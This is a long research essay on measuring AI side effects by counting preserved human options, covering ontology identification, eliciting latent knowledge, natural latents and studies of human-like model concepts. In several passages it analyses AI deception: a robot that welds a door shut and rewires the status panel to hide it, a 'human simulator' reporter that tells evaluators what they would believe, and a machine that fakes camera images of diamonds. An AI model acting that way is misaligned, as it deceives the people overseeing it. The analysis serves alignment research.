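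The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to Pattanaik and Xu's ranking of menus by size. Under that ranking, three options that someone finds dreadful offer as much freedom as three that they find wonderful. Sen held that judgments about freedom must consider what people value and have reason to value.

Ian Carter defended a value-free measure of freedom in a 1999 book. He distinguished the value of particular freedoms, such as the freedom to worship, from the value of having freedom as such. People make mistakes and can't foresee what they will want, so they benefit from having many possibilities open, including some with no known use. The argument for building machines that keep options open is similar. To avoid judging which possibilities are worthwhile, Carter measured them by their physical extent in space and time. A defender of this measure can reply to Taylor that a red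 light delays a driver for a minute, while a ban on religion closes off years of meetings, journeys and ceremonies.

Physical extent also makes the measure harder to manipulate through descriptions, since giving one movement two names doesn't make it larger. But in the room with the vase, loose marbles allow far more physical movement than an intact vase does, so a robot that followed such a measure would probably still break the vase. Carter can accept that this would be a mistake, because on his account the amount of freedom is only one of the things that matter, and the owner might value the freedom to keep the vase far more than its physical extent suggests. A value-free measure could therefore measure freedom correctly and still be a poor guide for the robot.

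### When dividing up the world is part of valuing

Filan treats the human representation as something a designer could obtain first and then use to protect what people value. If Aronowitz is right that how people divide up possibilities is part of how they value things, the two steps are harder to separate.

She argues that human divisions, unlike the representations of her hedge-maze robots, can't be worked out from current goals alone, because they also come from sources such as language and personal history. In one study she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. People also have a practical reason not to revise their divisions constantly, since every revision takes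 effort and means translating old knowledge into new categories.

The study is good evidence that current goals don't fully determine how people divide up events, but weaker evidence about values. A French speaker who treats a turn as a new event doesn't necessarily care more about turns than a German speaker does.

Aronowitz's case of Hamza is more persuasive. Hamza always chooses the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, and picks double-pane because it is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows a visible coating makes a much bigger difference, but doesn't use this distinction when he plans. Most people would say he has the right values and overlooked something. Aronowitz thinks that if Hamza consistently overlooks birds, he is ambivalent about them, and could resolve this by changing either his categories or his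 stated concern.

She pairs him with Zaid, who starts out indifferent to birds but picks up bird-related categories from planning with his brother. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to begin caring about birds, although she isn't sure everyone will find this intuitive.

A robot built to preserve Hamza's options would have to decide which of his distinctions to use. If it used the categories he plans with, it would keep single-pane and double-pane windows available but might let the coated ones disappear. If it used his stated concern, it would do the opposite. Aronowitz's account includes no automatic rule for choosing between the two, and asking Hamza could change how he divides the possibilities. So if her account is correct, using human concepts to count options requires a judgment about what people value, even when nobody ranks the outcomes.

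### Problems with copying present concepts

This does not mean that a machine should divide up the world exactly as people currently do. People can fail to notice distinctions on which their lives depend, such as whether the air contains carbon monoxide.

Carbon monoxide mattered to people before they had a concept of it. A designer could begin with two groups, "owner alive" and "owner dead", and apply Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm. If the owner stays in the room, the gas raises the probability of moving from "alive" to "dead", so the algorithm splits "alive" into two groups. The designer therefore needs human concepts to choose the original groups, but not to detect the hidden danger, which the algorithm finds from how the world behaves. The robot can then use the finer groups for prediction and still count options over the original two, so that everything else that affects the owner's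 health doesn't dilute the count.

This method can't supply goals that nobody has thought of yet. In another comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Kaj Sotala describes how American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody had needed to decide how far up this went until aeroplanes existed. The old rule would have made every pilot a trespasser, so Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that preserved only the options people could describe in 1850 would have had no reason to keep the sky open for air travel.

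Sotala suggests that people revise such concepts to serve values they already have. Flying high above a field did its owner no harm, and making pilots ask every landowner for permission would have made air travel impossible. A designer may therefore be able to anticipate new concepts from older, more basic concerns. But someone in 1850 could hardly have listed the particular options that would matter. A general measure of power or freedom has an advantage here, because money, land and free time are useful for many goals that nobody has thought of yet.

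Some existing concepts don't correspond to anything in the world. John Wentworth, who commented on the same post, gives the example of people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. A machine could try to preserve people's ability to believe that the ghosts are happy, which would reward deception. It could also try to preserve their ability to make the ghosts happy, but it isn't clear what that would mean if there are no ghosts.

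Another difficulty is that people care about different things. Suppose ten people share a house and each cares about a different yes-or-no distinction, one of which is whether the vase is intact. The coarsest description that captures all ten distinctions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. If the robot can change the other nine freely and draws a random reward for each state, the AUP penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.001. If it instead calculates a penalty from each person's description separately and averages them, the penalty is 0.025. In this example, keeping the descriptions separate protects the vase better than merging them into one very detailed description.

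Even one person doesn't have a single way of simplifying the world. In experiments published in 2022, the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues asked people to plan routes through mazes on a screen. People were more aware of obstacles that mattered to a good route than of obstacles they could ignore. Aronowitz gives the formula that Ho's group used for the value of a simplified representation c:

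VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where U(π_c) is how well the person can expect to do with the best plan made using c, and C(c) is the mental cost of using it. As an illustration, suppose that crossing the room safely is worth 10. Someone who represents the vase and the positions of the marbles can make a perfect plan at a cost of 2, for a total of 8. Representing the colours of the marbles as well raises the cost to 3 and lowers the total to 7, so it is better to ignore them.

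If the task is to fetch the red marble, also worth 10, representing the colours is worthwhile despite the extra deduction. Someone who represents them nets 7, while someone who doesn't has to guess, picks the right marble one time in three, and averages a net of about 1.3.

A robot that learned its concepts by watching people cross the room could paint all the marbles grey without losing any option it recognised. This is a serious problem for a measure of side effects, because the details people ignore during one task may be the ones they need for the next. To protect those details, the robot would have to combine the distinctions people make across many tasks, and someone would have to choose which tasks to include. The robot would also have to find those distinctions in its own model of the world, which may not be organised around vases, marbles or colours.

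## Ontology identification: finding human concepts in a machine's model

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things that human concepts refer to, such as an intact vase, in a machine's model of the world. (An ontology is the set of things and properties in terms of which an agent models the world.)

### The diamond maximiser

The Arbital reference article *Ontology identification problem* explains the problem through an imaginary machine that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine has unlimited computing power, so it can't fail for lack of intelligence.

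Suppose the designers of a machine meant to make diamonds know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the machine's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The machine's goal is a short program that counts type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. Experiments then show that atoms contain protons and neutrons. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six protons, and would still want diamonds. But if the machine adopts a model with no type-6 objects, the program will count zero diamonds whatever the machine does.

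The designers could instead make the machine consider only universes built from basic atoms. To explain the experiments, it would then have to assume that a giant computer made of basic atoms simulates nuclear physics and controls what its camera shows. It would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer and give no value to diamonds in ours. Defining the goal by what the camera shows doesn't work either, because the machine could put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

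The same problem can arise without any new physics. According to Arbital, it is likely to appear much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knew about.

Translating the goal can also require a value judgment. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The original goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the people who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. The machine could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in its new model.

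### De Blanc's map between ontologies

De Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate a goal automatically from an old model to a new one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The method applies to models with a finite number of states, where the probabilities of moving to each state after an action, and of each sensor reading in a given state, are known. The goal is a function U that assigns a value to every state of the old model. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state s the value U(φ(s)). The map can be probabilistic, in which case the value of s is the average of U over the old states it might map to, weighted by their probabilities.

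To choose φ, the method also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model in place of the other. For example, the agent could translate a state of the new model into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. The result should be nearly the same as if the agent had applied the action in the new model directly.

The method measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). This is zero if they are identical, and large if Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. The best maps minimise

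Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here Tᵃ is the table of transition probabilities for action a, A is the table of sensor probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. Each D is a sum over all the states in a table.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of a search program was:

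| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the fifth location and 0 to the others, as a person would expect.

But the right end is an easy case, because the agent's sensors identify it. If the goal had been to stand in the second location, the translated goal would have valued the second location at 1 and the third at about 0.5. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the middle location comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

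This vagueness would affect an option count. Suppose a person thinks of the corridor as four places to stand, and a robot walls them into the middle, leaving them only one place. The map matches that location to two of the four places, with probability one half each. Counting every place with a positive probability would give two options, and counting only places that are nearly certain would give none.

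De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It is too slow for large models and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It also matches states only by how they behave and what the sensors detect. If an heirloom vase and a shop copy look alike to the robot and break in the same way, the method can't determine which is the heirloom.

### How one wrong entry can remove all protection

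Let φ be the map a robot uses from its own states to human macrostates, let φ* be the correct map, and let K be the set of states the robot can still reach. The robot counts the macrostates in φ(K), but the options that remain are those in φ*(K). A macrostate only in φ(K) is an invented option, and one only in φ*(K) is a missed option.

When a state has the wrong label, the map misses the correct macrostate and adds a wrong one. The total number of options may still be right, because other reachable states can belong to the missing macrostate or to the one added by mistake. The error starts to matter when few genuine options remain, which is when an accurate count is most needed.

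Suppose a map sorts the states of the room with 171,700 marble arrangements into two human macrostates, "vase intact" and "vase broken". Its only error is that it labels one of the 343,400 states as intact when the vase is broken. Before the robot acts, both options are available, so the count is correctly 2. After breaking the vase, the robot can still reach the mislabeled state by rearranging the marbles, so the count stays at 2 and the robot incurs no penalty for breaking the vase.

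The opposite error does much less harm. If the map labels one state "broken" although the vase is intact, the count still falls from 2 to 1 when the vase breaks, because 171,699 other states have the correct label "intact".

### When the model changes and the map does not

A map that starts out correct can become wrong as the system learns. Suppose the robot's model first has one state for an intact vase and one for a broken vase, and later splits "broken" into ten patterns of shards. Nobody updates the map, so its old entry for "broken" now refers only to the first pattern. The robot can choose how to break the vase, and it produces the fourth pattern. The option count depends on how the program treats states that have no entry:

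| Treatment of states with no entry | Options at the start | Options after breaking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Count each as a new option | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Copy the label of the state they came from | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the old label gives the right answer here, but it fails if the split reveals a difference that people care about. For example, the model might start with a single state for "vase on the shelf" and later split it into two, one for a porcelain vase and one for a painted cardboard vase. If both new states inherit the label "vase kept", the robot can smash the porcelain vase and replace it with a cardboard one without lowering the count.

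Copying also requires a record of which old state each new state came from. A system that replaces its whole model, as the diamond maximiser did, may not have this record.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Instead of maintaining a map by hand, designers could train the system to answer questions about its own model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is difficult. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

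"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the swap or the tampering internally, but the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

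The designers add a reporter, a part of the system that uses its internal calculations to answer questions. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the system's model and translates them into human terms. For example, the model might record what is at every point in space, and the translator would look up where the diamond is.
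- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

Both give perfect answers in training, because people are right about all the training cases. They differ when a plan would fool people.

### A door and a panel

In one example, a robot is in a room whose only exit is a door that can be locked or open. The owner works the lock with a button, and a panel beside the door shows "locked" or "open", normally matching the lock. The robot could weld the door shut. It could also connect the panel directly to the button, so that the panel shows whatever the owner last asked for.

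A direct translator reports the state of the door, and a human simulator reports what the panel would lead the owner to believe. The options are "door open" and "door locked":

| Situation | Options counted by the door | Options counted by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 2 | 2 |
| Door welded shut, panel follows the lock | 1 | 1 |
| Door welded shut, panel follows the button | 1 | 2 |
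| Door works, panel stuck on "locked" | 2 | 1 |

In the third situation, the exit is gone, but the count over appearances still includes it. This count also gives the robot a reason to deceive the owner. Suppose that welding the door earns the robot 1 unit of reward, reconnecting the panel reduces its reward by 0.1, and losing an option carries a penalty of 5. If the robot counts options by the door, it nets at best −4 from welding it shut, so it leaves the door alone. If it counts by the panel, it can weld the door, reconnect the panel and net 0.9.

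Training cannot settle the matter if the door and panel always agree in the training cases. There are four combinations of door and panel, and a reporter can answer "open" or "locked" to each, which makes 16 possible reporters. Training fixes the answers to two combinations and leaves four reporters with perfect scores. They answer "open" if:

- the door is open;
- the panel shows "open";
- both are true;
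- at least one is true.

A designer could rule out the panel reporter by deliberately breaking some panels and labelling those cases according to the state of the door. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which one person operates the building, tries to fool the others, and then provides the labels. But the system might later find a form of tampering that no person understands. A reporter that simulated a very well-informed person would fail to report that tampering, even though it would pass every such test.

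They also consider penalties that might favour the translator even if both reporters give the same answers in training. For each, they look for a case in which it would fail:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | The translator becomes more complex as the system's own model grows |
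| Computation | The translator can reuse work the system has already done | Simulating people may be cheap in the training cases |
| Use of results from late in the system's calculation | The theft comes before the video that hides it | The reporter may learn early on that nobody will notice |

They think the computation penalty is more promising than the complexity penalty and leave it open for further research. Their standard is deliberately strict, and they reject a method if it has even one conceivable counterexample. Some methods that fail this standard might work on the systems people actually build.

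### A theorem about training on answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* made its argument informally. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem formally and prove limits on what training can guarantee. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model. Their version of the human simulator is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers that the system's evaluator would believe.

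They prove two main results about systems that always choose the best policy for their training objective:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every such system becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well.

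In the room with the door, the first result applies if the panel sometimes sticks during training and the person labeling the cases trusts the panel. The panel reporter then gets a perfect score and the door reporter doesn't. The second result applies if the panel never sticks during training, which leaves all four reporters tied.

The second result shows only that training may go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that choose between systems by examining their internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, and cite recent work on activation oracles, which are language models trained to explain what happens inside other models.

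The proofs assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem shows that honest reporting can fail even if the system's model has a variable for the door. It leaves ontology identification open, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if a question refers to something with no counterpart in the system's model.

### Can a method extend human concepts safely?

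Another argument concerns automated ontology identification, in which a program finds a human concept in a machine's model from a limited set of labelled examples. Suppose the program is guaranteed never to return "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to return "yes" correctly in at least one case beyond the examples.

A designer could add each newly answered case to the examples, train a new model and run the program again. If the designer can always find a suitable model, the process can stop only when the program has found every case where the answer is "yes". A few simple examples would then settle even cases where people would have to decide how to extend their concepts.

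Such decisions can depend on values. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. A program that correctly extends "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" to new cases must treat the two transformations differently, and it is hard to see how it could learn this from examples that contain no information about what people value. If this argument is right, no program can offer both guarantees from a few simple examples, but nobody has turned it into a formal proof.

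There are several replies:

- Repetition can't create information. If the original examples didn't determine the answer to a hard case, running the program again won't either, so the guarantees were too strong from the start.
- Small errors accumulate. If each new label has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 new labels are all right is only 37%.
- The process could take too long. A building with 500 on-off switches has about 10¹⁵⁰ possible settings, and the program might add only one case per round.
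- Some cases have no correct answer. If nobody has decided whether a diamond that has been taken apart and rebuilt is the same diamond, the program can answer "ambiguous", and a planner can choose plans that avoid the question.

The first three replies make the guarantees look unrealistic, which is close to the argument's intended conclusion. The last offers a way to manage with less, but the program still has to recognise which cases are ambiguous. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see the dog as a clear case of a healthy animal.

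### Making do with part of a map

Counting options requires the right grouping of states in the machine's model, but not a complete translation of the model or even the right names for the groups. A map that swapped the labels "intact" and "broken" for every vase would give the same counts as the correct map, because it would group the states in the same way.

The translator also needs only the concepts that distinguish the options on the list. To protect the exit, the robot has to recognise whether the door can open, but it doesn't need the concept of a hinge. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for a single question, which would make the translator simpler. They point out that even this translator could be very complex if the system's model is large enough.

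They also think that narrow elicitation, meaning correct answers to clear questions in clear cases, could be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can settle harder questions later. If someone used an unfamiliar technology to replace a chair with an identical one, a reporter wouldn't have to explain the technology. Its answer could be that something beyond human understanding had happened, but not that the chair looked the same because nobody had touched it.

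This seems promising for basic options such as staying alive or leaving a room. But the map has to be accurate in unusual situations as well as typical ones, because a planner searches for situations that score well. Suppose the map wrongly shows an exit in one in every thousand states that have none. A robot that compares 10,000 plans, each of which destroys the exit in a different way, would find about ten that appear to preserve it.

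Since invented options do more damage than missed ones, a designer might use a conservative map, which never overstates the options that remain. In the room with the door, the conservative reporter outputs "open" only if the door is open and the panel shows it as open. A conservative map works well with a minimum requirement, such as "the owner must always have an exit", because the robot can't meet the requirement with a false exit.

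A conservative reporter works less well with a penalty for losses. Suppose the door works but the panel is stuck on "locked". The reporter reports no exit, so the robot receives no penalty for welding the door shut. To detect every loss, a map must not understate the options available before the robot acts or overstate those left afterwards.

One way to achieve this is to calculate the loss under every map that fits the training cases and use the largest. The four reporters give these losses:

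| Action | Door | Panel | Both | At least one | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld the door and connect the panel to the button | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weld the door when the panel is already stuck on "locked" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the door alone but make the panel stick on "locked" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the largest loss protects the exit in the first two rows, even though nobody knows which reporter is right. The third row is a false alarm because the owner can still leave.

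A larger model would produce many more false alarms. For a yes-or-no question, each combination missing from the training cases doubles the number of maps that fit, so ten missing combinations leave 1,024 maps. A robot that had to preserve options under all of them would protect almost every unfamiliar distinction, much as it did when it counted its own states. The designer therefore needs some reason to set most of these maps aside. Such a reason would be easier to find if machines tended to learn the same concepts as people.

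## Where a human-like representation could come from

Machines may learn many human concepts without anyone specifying them. John Wentworth has defended this idea, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in one part of the world, such as the path of each air molecule, has no predictable effect elsewhere. A short summary, including facts such as the temperature, captures what does affect distant parts. If the world generally works this way, people and machines that learn to predict it should settle on many of the same summaries.

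### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to everyday signs that different agents form matching concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have a short list of likely meanings before they hear it. The paper also proves conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's.

Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and both models make the same predictions about them. To explain how the observations are connected, each model uses a latent variable, something nobody observes directly. For instance, the unknown bias of a die explains why the first 500 rolls resemble the next 500. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

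- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. Anyone can measure it from either of two distant parts of the gas, and someone who already knows it can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part by examining those in the other.

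If Alice's latent Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Anything the two observations have in common has to pass through Bob's latent, and each observation determines Λ, so Bob's latent must determine it too. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent can be a function of each only if she can work it out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

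The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches usually have the same majority, and seeing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. Any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A small average error can therefore include a few cases of complete uncertainty, and a planner might seek out those cases.

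In the room with the vase, natural latents could remove the marbles from the description without anyone judging how important they are. Suppose children scatter the marbles at random every afternoon and nobody touches the vase. Let X₁ be the room this morning and X₂ the room tomorrow morning. The vase's condition is visible on both mornings and nothing else connects X₁ and X₂, so the condition is a natural latent. An option measure over its two values, intact and broken, would protect the vase however finely the camera recorded the marbles.

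But the vase's condition is natural here because it lasts, not because anyone cares about it. If the children go on holiday, the marbles stay where they are, so the latent has to include their arrangement. If the vase breaks and nobody sweeps up, the pattern of shards also lasts, so "broken" again divides into n conditions.

The result also depends on the choice of observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the left and right halves of the room, taken at the same moment, and the vase is on the left. Each photograph shows which marbles are in its half, and so which are in the other. If the marbles were scattered at random, the photographs share no other information. The natural latent now has eight values, one for each way to divide three coloured marbles between the halves, and no longer includes the vase. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide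 what they observe.

They also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also strong, since a machine might predict much better than people do. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. Bob's own latent may be far more detailed than Alice's, so an option measure computed over Bob's states could still be diluted.

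### Do models group objects as people do?

Researchers often compare human and machine concepts with the odd-one-out task. A person or model sees three objects, such as a vase, a jug and a hammer, and picks the one least like the others. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million of these choices from language models, covering 1,854 objects, and summarised them in 66 dimensions. Xinhua (2025) reported that the dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. Models that handle images as well as text made the most human-like choices.

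E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, measured the remaining gap on 453,642 sets of three objects. Guessing matches the human choice 33.3% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, the ceiling is about 68.7%. Three open models had these results:

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training on human choices |
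|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

When it answered immediately, the largest model scored only about a tenth of the way from guessing to the ceiling. With reasoning, it scored about 62% of the way, and training added little more. The training examples included explanations based on the dimension that had apparently decided each human choice. Adding that dimension to the smallest model's prompt, without training, lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%, so a model can be given the right concept and still not use it as people would.

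Agreement also depends on how broad the distinctions are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested vision models on three kinds of odd-one-out question. They then trained the models on many simulated human judgements from a teacher model that had learned from real ones.

| What the question tests | Before training | After training | Human benchmark |
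|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Models can score above the human benchmark because the correct answer is the one most people chose. Before training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training moved its representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. Two of Google's Gemini models, which also process language, did about as well as the better untrained vision models.

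The scores on boundaries are encouraging because an option measure depends on which things are treated as the same. But some of the models that did best without further training were classifiers, which had learned from labels that people wrote, so their boundaries came partly from people. The models most needed training on broad distinctions, which an option measure relies on to keep fine detail from outweighing everything else.

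### Who chose the number of groups?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from classic psychology experiments, in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories such as furniture and birds. It grouped each model's internal representations of the items and measured how closely the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, so size was not the main factor.

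The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models, the similarity between an item and its category had a correlation below 0.2 with human ratings. Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the centre of the group).

The first term is the mutual information between an item and its group, which is higher when the groups are smaller. A low L means a few tight groups summarise the items well. The models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively while people keep distinctions useful for flexible reasoning. Part of the models' advantage probably comes from the clustering method, which looks for groups with a small spread.

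If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for option counts. A system that compresses efficiently gains little by distinguishing two things that are nearly always interchangeable, such as a vase and a copy of it, even if the difference would matter enormously to the owner.

The comparison also doesn't address the central problem of how finely to divide items, because the researchers set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories. The overlap therefore shows that models and people group items similarly when the number of groups is fixed, but not that a model's representation would produce that number on its own. The odd-one-out task has a similar limitation. It can show that a vase is more like a jug than like a hammer, but not whether the vase and the jug are similar enough to count as one option.

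All four studies also test kinds of object, but many options concern the condition of a single object. A model could match people perfectly on vases, jugs and hammers without representing the difference between an intact vase and a cracked one.

### Actions and abstract concepts

Options depend on what people can do with things, and language models seem weaker at representing this. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues) compared representations of about 4,442 concepts in people and language models. Models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor features. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training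 on images. Models that also learn from video or from controlling robots might come closer still.

Results for words in general are better. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models' ratings were closer to the human ratings, although size explained only about 16% of the variation. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts learned from text alone could predict human judgements. Training models to follow instructions also seems to help. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models with this training agreed more closely with people, even for 213 emotion words such as "dread" and "alienation".

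The way a model is questioned can greatly change how human-like it appears. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories, including emotion, social life and word association, and checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. Compared with people, the models gave too many word associations and mentioned too few emotions and internal states. But when the models were asked to rate nouns on 14 named dimensions, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human correlation.

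Models therefore appear to have many human dimensions available but don't use them in a human way unless asked. A designer might get a better partition by asking a model whether two outcomes differ in a way people care about than by counting the groups in its internal representation. The model would still have to answer honestly, which is the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator.

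The models in *The Grounding Gap* also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that all capable models are converging on one representation of reality. Even if they are, that representation may differ from the human one.

Researchers also disagree about how far models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a model's width and depth even when two models have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the items in one model and recalculated the score many times to see how high it could get by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues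 (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove evidence of convergence when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a stronger version of the hypothesis may need tests based on tasks as well as similarity scores.

Agreement between models on which states are nearest neighbours would not be enough for an option measure. Two models might both place a chipped vase closest to an intact one, while only one of them treats the chipped and intact vases as the same.

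### Clues in the way people left the room

Other methods infer what people care about from the state of their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues observed that a robot usually starts work in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. For each of many possible sets of preferences, their algorithm calculates how likely the place would be to end up as the robot finds it if the people there had those preferences.

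Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times, and a person who didn't care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of walking through it on each crossing. Such a person would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving the vase intact. If the robot starts out 50% sure that the person cares, finding the vase intact makes it about 99.9% sure. The marbles are scattered, as they probably would be if nobody minded where they were, so the robot infers that no particular arrangement matters.

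This is a clever way to get information without extra human effort, but it reveals which outcomes people have chosen, not which options they value. Children who scatter the marbles every afternoon may care a lot about being able to move them, but a robot that saw only the scattered marbles would have no reason to avoid gluing them down. The method also depends on people having had a reason to disturb things. In one of the paper's gridworlds, the vase stood away from the person's route, so finding it intact gave almost no evidence about whether the person cared about it.

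The researchers also gave the algorithm a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, so it only had to find their weights. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a 2021 sequel by David Lindner and others, instead used features learned by a neural network. Simulated robots could then reproduce a skill after seeing a single moment of it. With this method, nobody has to write the list by hand, but the network's training determines which differences the robot can learn about.

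### Asking which features may change

A robot can also ask people which features of its environment it may change. In a 2018 paper on minimax-regret querying, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh described a robot that knows it may change some features and must not change others. It treats the rest as forbidden until it has permission. Since people have limited patience, the robot can ask about only a few features, so it chooses the questions that limit how much it could lose by not having asked something else.

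For example, suppose that breaking the vase would save the robot 3 units of effort compared with a harmless detour, that gluing the marbles would save 2, and that the robot can ask one question. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the answer is no but gluing would have been allowed, so it spends 2 units more than necessary. If it asks about the marbles, the worst case is that the answer is no but breaking the vase would have been allowed, so it spends 3 more than necessary. It should therefore ask about the vase.

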